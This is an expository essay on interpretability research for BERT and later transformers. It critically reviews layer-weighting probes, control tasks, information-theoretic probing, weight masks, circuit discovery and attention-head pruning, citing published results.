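A hidden state's share of the final vector is its token weight times its layer's weight. Suppose GridLoc is predicting the tense of "my dog is hairy". If it gives "is" a token weight of 0.8 at layer 7 and gives layer 7 a weight of 0.3, that hidden state, one of 72, supplies 24% of the final vector.

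The added flexibility makes the probe harder to interpret, because the recurrent network can do part of the task before the classifier receives any input. On the test for swapped words, GridLoc puts its weight on the swapped pair if there is one. In a normal sentence, it favours prepositions, determiners and punctuation, where a swap would be easy to notice. Choosing between these patterns already requires some evidence about whether words are swapped. Good accuracy could therefore partly reflect what the recurrent network learned in training, which is a long-standing concern about probes.

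Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the uncased version of BERT-base for all ten SentEval tasks. They used 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data.

### Unstable layers and stable tokens

The layer weights, averaged over sentences, agreed with the re-analysis. Surface tasks favoured the lower layers, while syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped from the middle layers upwards. Kendall's τ between a task's top layer and its level was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones alone. Niu and colleagues consider this result more robust because each task now contributes 600 data points. However, these points come from 30 successive states of the probe in each of 20 runs, and states from the same run are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 20 measurements per task, all on the same BERT.

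The average weights don't show how much the weights varied across sentences and seeds. Three sentences from the swapped-words test received very different layer weights. The layer with the most weight varied across the test sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another, and only the first seed produced a cluster of sentences at layer 12. In one run on the out-of-place word test, the average weights kept changing until about the fifteenth pass.

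| Task | Where the token weights settle | Variation in top layer (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | The CLS marker | 1.47 |
| Word from a list | That word | 0.79 |
| Tree depth | Different tokens at different layers | 0.58 |
| Top-level phrases | The first one or two words | 1.03 |
| Swapped words | The swapped pair | 1.95 |
| Tense | The verb, or a piece with its ending | 2.36 |
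| Subject number | The subject noun, or a piece with its ending | 1.19 |
| Object number | The object noun, or a piece with its ending | 0.90 |
| Word out of place | The replaced noun or verb | 1.59 |
| Reversed clauses | The conjunction | 0.95 |

Niu and colleagues attribute the variation between sentences to BERT and use it to argue for weights that adapt to each sentence. The differences between seeds are a reason to doubt that attribution. If BERT kept the relevant information at layer 4 for one sentence and layer 9 for another, independently trained probes should find it there, and their spreads over the same test set should match. The spreads were 2.16 and 0.78, so the two probes disagreed about at least some sentences.

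Neighbouring layers are similar, which leaves the weights of the scalar mix poorly determined and may also explain why GridLoc's layer weights are unstable. Its token weights are better constrained, because moving weight from the verb to an article greatly changes the classifier's input vector. For nearly every sentence, the token weights picked the same word at all layers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites Niu and colleagues as showing that reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. The point about training is fair, but GridLoc's most regular patterns were in token position.

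Tree depth, the number of levels in a sentence's syntax tree, was the one exception. For this task, the favoured token changed from layer to layer according to part of speech. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7, punctuation at 7.2 and nouns at 7.3. These categories all belong to a single level of the supposed pipeline, yet their peaks are spread over four layers. Niu and colleagues also take the pattern as proof that the probe had not just memorised its task, because it was given no information about parts of speech. That claim is a little too strong, because there are few prepositions and punctuation marks and they are very common, so the probe could have learned to pick out "of" and "to" individually without any general category of preposition.

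### Whether a large weight means importance

All these readings assume that a hidden state with a large weight is important to the probe. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is controversial for attention weights, but think that research, including papers by Serrano and Smith and by Wiegreffe and Pinter (both 2019), mostly supports it. By contrast, *The Geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) cites work concluding that attention weights often do not correlate with a token's importance for the final prediction.

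A vector with a large weight can contribute less to a prediction than one with a small weight, because its contribution also depends on how the classifier scores it. Suppose a probe adds 0.9 of vector A to 0.1 of vector B, and a linear classifier gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 5. The total is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of which comes from B. Removing A would leave the prediction unchanged.

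The networks that compute the attention weights can overfit, as can the classifier, because gradient descent adjusts both to lower the same loss. Niu and colleagues argue that the attention weights avoid overfitting because training does not optimise the weights themselves. De Vries and colleagues had already warned that the simpler layer weights could overfit.

Even a reliable token weight identifies a position, but not necessarily the word that supplied the information. By layer 9, the hidden state at "clay" also contains information that attention has brought in from the rest of the sentence. The weights on CLS in the sentence-length task are a clear example. CLS is the same token in every input, so its hidden state can encode the length only through information from other tokens.

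One could test the premise by closing the gates with the largest weights, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, and counting how many predictions change. Closing an equal number of randomly chosen gates would give a baseline. I expect the test to support the premise more strongly for token weights than for layer weights, because a neighbouring layer can usually substitute for a closed one.

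### Shallow features near the top

SentEval can only reveal the ten properties it tests. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, looked for properties without choosing them in advance. They passed 6,507 English sentences through BERT-base and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each of the first five directions, they read the sentences at both extremes and looked for shared properties. They did this for the CLS vector and for the vector of the root, the word at the head of the sentence's grammatical structure, usually the main verb.

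The root vectors still grouped sentences partly by length and wording at layer 11, which suggests that meaning had not taken over towards the top. At layer 3 they mostly separated sentences by particular verbs, such as "have", or "said" next to quotation marks. The correlation between the strongest direction and sentence length was −0.62 at layer 6 and 0.57 at layer 11. Other groups at layer 11 included technical instructions and sentences beginning with "there's". The CLS vectors also mostly sorted sentences by length and type, separating short conversational replies from quotations and headings. Nikolaev and Padó suggest that such features persist because they help with BERT's pretraining tasks.

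Sentence length, which Jawahar and colleagues could predict best from layer 3, is still prominent at layer 11. This fits the idea of parallel stripes better than that of a pipeline in which each level replaces the last. The upper layers could still encode semantic information in many weaker directions that nobody inspected, since the first three directions accounted for only 36% of the variation in the root vectors at layer 11.

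### The layer order in newer models

Recent studies mostly support a weaker claim than the pipeline, namely that grammar is readable at nearly every depth and meaning is easiest to read somewhere in the middle. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Among the 56 probing studies that reported a location, the middle layers most often gave the best results, but the studies typically described syntax as stronger in those layers, not confined to them. The review favours a gradual, overlapping transformation over a strict pipeline and cites Niu and colleagues for that view. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database.

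*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". It also compares paraphrases, which express the same meaning with a different structure. Its similarity score, which needs no trained probe, measures whether sentences that lie close together in one set have partners that lie close together in the other, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. The largest model tested is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters.

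Similarity between sentences with the same structure stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the token vectors end to end. Similarity between paraphrases started low, rose towards the middle layers and fell clearly only at the last layer. Smaller models from Google and Alibaba showed qualitatively similar results.

Acevedo and colleagues then averaged the vectors of sentences with the same structure and removed the component along that average from each sentence's vector. A probe's best accuracy at identifying the structure fell from 0.85 to 0.10, while the success rate at matching paraphrases rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Removing the component along the average of a sentence's translations instead left accuracy on structure at 0.85 and cut paraphrase matching to 0.66. Information about structure and meaning is therefore partly separable, even though both are found in the same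 layers. The experiments did not alter the model's vectors while it generated text, so they show what information DeepSeek-V3 encodes but not whether it uses that information.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, to predict each word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer, which agrees with the nearly flat results for tense in Jawahar and colleagues' data. The dictionary form was harder to predict in deeper layers. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy fell less for nonlinear probes, so some of the information that seems to disappear is still present in a form that linear probes cannot read.

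*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) examined the relations that connect parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. Different relations were easiest to detect at different layers, and accuracy often fell in the later ones, so information about longer passages is not concentrated in the last layers either.

Some studies still find a clear order, such as *Derivational Probing* (2025), which reports that BERT builds sentence structure from the bottom up. In "The match ended in a goalless draw", the links inside "a goalless draw" should appear at lower layers than those that attach the main parts of the sentence to "ended". Links to the main verb had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types and both sizes of BERT tested, averaged over five seeds. But the study uses the expected-layer formula that Niu and colleagues reject. Links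 to the main verb might score higher only because their gains are spread over more layers. Ruling that out would require checking the curve of gains for each kind of link.

Attempts to draw boundaries between levels have a related problem. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated two boundaries in each of six models and resampled the data 1,000 times to see how much the estimates varied. The 95% interval for the first boundary ran from layer 2 to layer 24 in Llama-3-8B and from layer 3 to layer 62 in Llama-3-70B, too wide to be much help in locating the boundary. Only Qwen1.5-14B had narrow intervals, with the first boundary at layer 2 and the second between layers 6 and 8.

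Gerald Penn, one of GridLoc's creators, has since co-written a paper that reports evidence for the old order, in which syntax comes before meaning. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compare the directions and lengths of hidden states instead of training probes. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors of other tokens that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a word's magnet strength and whether it is a function or content word reached 0.8, then weakened with depth. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models process syntax in earlier layers than meaning. But function words are also the most frequent words in English,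 and frequency alone might produce the same correlation.

Liu and colleagues then replaced strong magnets in fine-tuned versions of BERT with zero vectors. Zeroing the early repelling ones cut accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from 91% to below 10% but left the semantic task largely unaffected, while zeroing late attracting ones had the opposite effect. Unlike most of the evidence on layer order, this experiment intervenes in the model. However, it varies the words as well as the depth, because the early and late magnets are different words. A tagger has to label every "the" and "was", whereas the sentiment of a review seldom depends on them. For comparison, Liu and colleagues zeroed equal numbers of random tokens, which controls for the number of words removed but not the kind. Zeroing the same function words at an early layer and again at a late one would separate the effect of depth from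 the effect of the words.

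## Masks on BERT's weights as an alternative to trained probes

The layer weights in the last two sections came from probes with their own parameters, and a probe with enough parameters can learn a task that BERT never learned. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proposed removing parts of BERT instead of adding a classifier to it. Their probe freezes BERT's weights and learns which of them to set to zero, so whatever it finds should already have been in BERT. It outscored an ordinary probe on three tasks. But choosing which weights to remove is also a form of learning. Researchers who later used masks to locate circuits changed much of the original method.

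### Random labels as a test of the probe

Suppose a probe assigns the right part of speech to 97% of words. The hidden states may encode parts of speech, or they may only make each word easy to recognise, with the probe learning from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "dog" draws "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labelled an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

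Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. For dependencies, the control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with 1,000 units scored slightly higher on these random rules (93.0) than on the real grammar (92.3).

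Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to recognise, which helps the probe guess their parts of speech. The same could be true of BERT's lower layers. If so, some of the published layer curves partly show where words are easy to recognise.

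Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had detected more than position.

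### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property from hidden states and learning the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the hidden states R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a label T before seeing the hidden state R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), except by chance on a finite test set, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of H(T | R). On this view, deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse.

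The same framework has a more troubling implication, which is that BERT's hidden states hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text. They can't hold more, because BERT computes them from the sentence and processing data cannot add information to it. They don't hold less, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so someone could in principle recover the words from the vectors. The same argument applies to a BERT with random weights.

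Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so a lookup table solves the task. Selectivity then favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the study's other comparisons suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hidden states that clearly separate words make any table of labels easier to learn.

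Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector, to see what context adds in practice. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and the best on fastText to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because its hidden states also identify the word. The probes for the other six languages therefore evidently failed to extract everything from limited data. For dependency labels, BERT's largest advantage was 12% of the initial uncertainty, again in English.

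If BERT and the raw text hold the same information, a probe can only show how easy that information is to extract from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease but do not offer one. One way to measure it is the compression score that Fayyaz and colleagues applied to BERT and XLNet. Another is to count how many choices a probe requires before BERT performs the task.

### Probing by subtraction

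Cao and colleagues count those choices by restricting the probe to removing weights. With φ for BERT's weights, z for the masks and f for the masked model with its output layer, training minimises

average of Loss(f(x; φ · z), y) + λ · (average probability that a mask is nonzero)

over sentences x with labels y. The masks follow the Hard Concrete distribution, and φ never changes. Only the output layer is new. For parts of speech and entities, it is a linear classifier on the last hidden states. For parsing, it scores pairs of words as possible head and dependent.

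The sparsity penalty λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, so the masks can adapt to the task before they have to become sparse. It then rises linearly over the next half and stays at its maximum for the last quarter. In the main experiments, which ran for 30 passes through the data, the maximum was 1. The learning rate for the masks was 4,000 times that for the output layer.

One mask can cover a single weight or many.

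| One mask per | Weights covered | Masks in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 589,824 | 72 |
| Neuron | 768 | 55,296 |
| Weight | 1 | About 42 million |

These counts treat all 72 matrices as 768 by 768. BERT's feed-forward matrices are four times that size, so the true numbers of finer masks may be higher.

Cao and colleagues measure a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to transmit its parameters. Each mask is either open or closed, so it takes one bit. They compare the masks with a trained probe that has a hidden layer and reads BERT's last hidden states. That probe's parameters are real numbers, which they count as 1 to 32 bits each. At full size, it has about 1.2 million parameters, so even at one bit each it is 21 times as complex as a set of neuron masks.

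With one mask per matrix, the whole probe takes 72 bits. That is enough to store arbitrary tags for only 18 words if there are 16 tags to choose from, so the masks can't contain a dictionary. They still gave high accuracy on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the rival probe's accuracy had already fallen sharply at around 20,000 bits. However, training also added an output layer to BERT, which the 72 bits don't include. For parts of speech, this layer has more than 10,000 real-valued weights, which could store a good deal about individual words. The comparison between the probes is still fair because both have this layer.

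### Higher scores on BERT, mixed scores on random models

The main comparison is between neuron masks and the full-size hidden-layer probe. Each was also trained on two randomised versions of BERT, one with only the layers reset and one with the pretrained word embeddings reset too. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, the share of words with the right head and label for parsing, and F1 for entities.

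| Task | Probe | Pretrained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Masks | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Masks | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | Hidden layer | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Entities | Masks | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Entities | Hidden layer | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The masks did better on pretrained BERT in all three tasks, by up to ten points in parsing. Some of this lead probably comes from the masks' access to more of the network. The hidden-layer probe reads only the last layer, where Fayyaz and colleagues found dependencies harder to extract than at layer 8, while masks can switch off the blocks between those layers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that masks benefit from using the entire model. A hidden-layer probe on a weighted sum of all layers would have been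 a fairer comparison.

They also conclude that masks are less able to learn a task on their own, because masks score lower on random models. The table clearly supports this only for entities with everything reset. For parts of speech, the masks scored higher than the hidden-layer probe on both random models. For parsing, they were level with the probe when the layers were reset and three points lower when everything was reset.

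The penalty can reverse the result. With the maximum λ raised from 1 to 125, the masks scored 84.86 for parts of speech on pretrained BERT and 86.10 on the version with reset layers. For entities, the scores were 50.67 and 57.56. Cao and colleagues think this setting demands too much sparsity, which is plausible. But a researcher who used only that penalty would conclude that pretraining had made BERT worse at both tasks.

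### Where the surviving weights lie

A trained mask also shows which weights the task needed. Cao and colleagues counted the nonzero weights in the attention heads of each layer. These were concentrated lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and higher still for entities. In the model with reset layers, the nonzero weights were spread evenly across layers, so mask training doesn't favour particular layers by itself.

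This is the same order that Tenney and colleagues reported, but the method doesn't use mixing weights or expected layers, so the objections to those measures don't apply.

The evidence is still limited, partly because three tasks can come in only six orders, so a random order would match the expected one a sixth of the time. The penalty also differed between tasks, because Cao and colleagues chose the strongest of four settings that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned BERT. By their published scores, that was 25 for parts of speech and parsing but 5 for entities. A weaker penalty leaves more weights open, possibly in layers that a stronger one would have emptied. Repeating the count at equal sparsity would show whether the order depends on the difference in penalty.

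### Learning by removal

Most of the 87.53 accuracy on a model with reset layers probably comes from the word embeddings, which were not reset. Pimentel and colleagues' results show how accurately a fixed vector per word can predict tags, and even fine-tuning every weight of the same reset model reached only 86.47. The accuracy of 71.53 with everything reset is a more serious problem for a method that is meant to find only what pretraining put there. Random embeddings contain nothing about grammar, but they do distinguish one word from another, so the masks and the output layer must have learned which words take which tags.

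Masks alone leave plenty of room for learning, since 55,296 of them can select 2⁵⁵²⁹⁶ different subnetworks. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) trained masks that switched off units in a network with random weights, and reached 91.9% accuracy on handwritten digits. Cao and colleagues cite work that uses masks instead of fine-tuning to teach models new tasks.

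The training loss also affects which weights a mask keeps. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs that share many words usually do follow, and BERT relied on this shortcut. They then froze the fine-tuned weights and trained masks with a loss in which examples the shortcut already solves count for less. The resulting subnetworks did better than the full model on pairs where the shortcut fails, and kept at least 95% of its performance on ordinary data with up to 70% of the weights removed. Liu and colleagues infer that the biased model already contained a less biased solution, but mask training may instead have assembled one from parts that had never worked together.

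One way to test this is to invert the mask, removing the weights it kept and keeping the rest. If those weights already performed a function in the full model, removing them should damage that function and leave others mostly intact. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tried this on BERT-Small and several vision models in *Break It Down*. They trained BERT to pick the odd one out of four sentences, where the other three had, for example, a singular subject and a singular verb. One mask isolated the part of the task about the subject's number, and another the part about the verb's. Across their models, removing the weights a mask had kept often hurt that mask's part of the task more than the other part, though most models did not separate the two perfectly.

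The same three researchers then dropped the output layer in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). They trained a mask on a single attention or feed-forward block so that its outputs clustered by a hypothesised variable, such as whether the subject is singular. To test the clusters, they stored one example output per label and gave each new output the label of the nearest example. This classifier has little capacity to learn the task itself.

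They also built a test with a known right answer. A small transformer received three numbers, a, b and c, and a marker for one of two tasks. The first task required the remainders of a and b after division by fixed numbers, while c was irrelevant. Masks and linear probes found the remainders of a and b but not that of c. Nonlinear probes reliably recovered the remainder of c as well, presumably by computing it themselves from traces of c. Hewitt and Liang worried about this failure, but linear probes avoided it too, so the result does not favor masks over linear probes.

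### From probing to finding circuits

Masks trained on human labels show what a model can be made to compute, but not how it produces its own output. To address this, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed the added output layer and trained the masks to keep the model's own predictions instead of matching human labels. They also masked activations rather than weights, replacing a masked-out component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. For example, GPT-2 should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, but the corrupted prompt gives it no reason to prefer later years.

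The results depended heavily on the replacement value. Conmy and colleagues compared the masks with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is roughly chance. On the war-dates task, masks scored 0.806 when the replacement values were corrupted activations and 0.163 when they were zeros. The hand-made circuits contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

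Conmy and colleagues also repeated Cao and colleagues' test on a small language model with scrambled weights. Masks with zeros, and to some extent masks with corrupted activations, could still partly reproduce the intact model's behaviour. Their own algorithm, which tests and removes one connection at a time, was less prone to this. They conclude that masks are "somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist".

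Masks can miss real components too. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and mask training kept only one of them. A sparsity penalty encourages this, because keeping the second head increases the penalty without improving the output. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tries to detect such interactions by intervening on whole sets of heads at once and shrinking the sets as training proceeds.

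Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, moved the masks to the connections between components. A head may use the output of one earlier head and ignore another's, which a single mask on either component can't express. The input to component i becomes

sum over earlier components j of z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j

where y_j is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted one. This is the gate formula of De Cao and colleagues, with the corrupted output as the baseline.

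The method found the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, it kept 1,041 of 3.87 million connections for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.00% to 79.25%, but the circuit gave the same answer as the full model in only 90% of cases. The circuit must therefore have been right in some cases where the full model was wrong, so accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. A second circuit, for prompts with worked examples, shared 653 connections with the first. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly can misrepresent the model's computation.

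Some later studies stay closer to the original method. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses Cao and colleagues' objective and rounds the finished masks to 0 or 1. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) masks the weights of language models to find a subset that predicts the next word from the current word alone. The paper calls this subset a subnetwork rather than a circuit because the weights need not belong to particular heads or layers that carry out identifiable steps. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) jointly masks weights and connections in speech models.

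*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) trains masks to find heads whose removal makes a model prefer the right answer over a distracting one in the prompt. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove connections in a way that should carry over to new behaviours, so researchers would not have to train a new mask for each one.

Several studies, including *Break It Down* and *Bigram Subnetworks*, have replaced the Hard Concrete gate with a sigmoid that becomes steeper during training until every mask is close to 0 or 1. This removes the random noise. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) trained five masks for the same task with different random seeds and got identical circuits. As with the layer weights, agreement between runs doesn't rule out other solutions that would work equally well.

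*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) adds a different check by comparing trained masks with 20 random masks of the same size and similar activation strength. It trains the masks on feed-forward neurons in one layer of Qwen and Llama models, with three seeds. The comparison tests whether the chosen neurons do better than an arbitrary set, but not whether mask training would have found an equally good set in a model without the ability. Testing that would also require training masks on a scrambled copy of the model.

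## Gates on attention heads in BERT and Llama 3

Switching off one of BERT-base's 144 attention heads usually barely changes the model's accuracy. Experiments on BERT and on Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, give only limited support to the idea that a few important heads hold the knowledge a task requires and that studying them would explain the model. Several different sets of heads can often do the same task, so a head may look essential in one run and useless in the next.

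### Scoring heads and training their gates

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate ξ on the output of every head in a fine-tuned BERT-base. They scored each head by how steeply the loss changes as its gate moves:

I = average over inputs of |∂Loss / ∂ξ|

The gates stay at 1 and the formula uses only the slopes, so one forward and one backward pass per input scores all 144 heads. Michel and colleagues then removed heads, starting with the lowest scores. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT could lose 40% of its heads without a noticeable drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when more were removed.

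The absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling. If opening a gate slightly would raise the loss on one sentence and lower it equally on another, the head still gets a high score. But the score then doesn't show whether a head is helpful or harmful, and some heads are harmful. In a translation model that Michel and colleagues also tested, removing a single head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads, and improved it for four of those.

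The slope also describes each head with all the others in place. When Michel and colleagues reduced a single BERT layer to its best head, accuracy fell by less than one point, whichever layer they chose. But the model did not work with so few heads in every layer at once. A layer can apparently lose most of its heads only because the other layers still have theirs.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* trains Hard Concrete gates on the heads of a translation model instead of measuring slopes. Closing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. The last heads to close were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. This encouraged the view that the model relies mainly on a few specialised heads, although the ten remaining heads may have been enough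 only because the encoder kept training.

### Pruning BERT to 90% of its performance

Prasanna and colleagues asked whether the heads that survive pruning could explain how BERT solves a task. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard suite of language-understanding tests, with five random seeds for each task. They then applied Michel and colleagues' score to the 12 feed-forward blocks as well as the heads:

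1. Score every head and block in one backward pass.
2. Remove the 10% of heads and the one block with the lowest scores.
3. Repeat as long as the model keeps at least 90% of its original performance.
4. Continue with heads alone and then with blocks alone, under the same limit.

The importance of a head in BERT depends partly on the rest of the network. When Prasanna and colleagues removed only heads, they could stay within the limit by keeping 22% of them, but they had to keep 49% when they also removed feed-forward blocks.

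The five seeds also disagreed about which heads to keep. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if runs agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across the tasks, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. If half the heads survive in each run, two runs will agree on 50% of heads by chance, and these kappas correspond to agreement on 58 to 66%.

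Part of this disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Each seed gave the output layer different starting weights, so the five runs pruned five different fine-tuned BERTs. Michel and colleagues had tested a single fine-tuned BERT on two sets of MNLI data from different sources. The effects of removing each head correlated at more than 0.5 between the two sets, so head importance within one model is evidently not just noise.

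But many choices seem to have been close to arbitrary, because most heads had similarly low importance scores. A slight change in the scores could decide which heads were removed first. In a later article, Prasanna and colleagues suggest that most heads may be redundant, or that they may hold different information that the importance score is too crude to detect.

Similar tasks did not reliably share heads either. Two GLUE tasks involve judging whether two texts are paraphrases, one using news sentences and the other using questions from Quora. The Quora task shared about as many surviving heads with MNLI as with the other paraphrase task.

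### Retraining the "bad" subnetworks

Prasanna and colleagues called the parts that survived a "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one from the parts that pruning had removed. They tested each subnetwork in two ways. In the first test, they switched off the rest of the fine-tuned model. In the second, they also reset the subnetwork's parts to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again.

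Each cell below gives the score before and after retraining, averaged over five seeds. The scores are correlations for grammaticality and similarity, and accuracies for the other tasks.

| Task | Full BERT | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
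| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.86 |
| Grammaticality | 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.41 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.61 |

Before retraining, the good subnetworks always did best and the bad ones worst. The fine-tuned model therefore depended more on the components in the good subnetworks, although the test favours those components because Prasanna and colleagues chose and tested them on the same data. After retraining, much of the difference disappeared, and on MNLI the good and bad subnetworks both reached 0.80.

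This makes it hard to argue that BERT keeps its knowledge of a task in the surviving parts. If no other parts held what MNLI requires, a subnetwork built mainly from discarded parts should have done much worse, even after retraining. Either the discarded parts also held useful knowledge, or fine-tuning could teach the task to almost any large piece of BERT. In both cases, a head can survive pruning without holding anything unique.

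The retrained bad subnetworks scored 0.67 on average over all nine tasks, while a subnetwork of the same size that started from random weights scored only 0.52, so the parts that pruning discards still hold much that is useful from pretraining.

But the comparison is flawed because the good and bad subnetworks overlap. Most good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so the discarded parts were too few to build a bad one of equal size. If pruning keeps 60% of the parts, for example, the bad subnetwork consists of the 40% that pruning removed plus another 20% of the model from the parts it kept, so a third of the bad subnetwork is also in the good one.

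A smaller experiment avoids the overlap by using three sets with no heads or blocks in common. Prasanna and colleagues collected the heads and blocks that had survived under all five seeds, which made up 10 to 30% of the model. They compared these "super-survivors" with two sets of the same size, one made up of the parts least likely to survive and the other chosen at random from the rest. After retraining, the three sets scored as follows:

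| Task | Always guessing the commonest answer | Super-survivors | Random parts | Least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| MNLI | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase, questions | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
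| Paraphrase, news | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (small dataset) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

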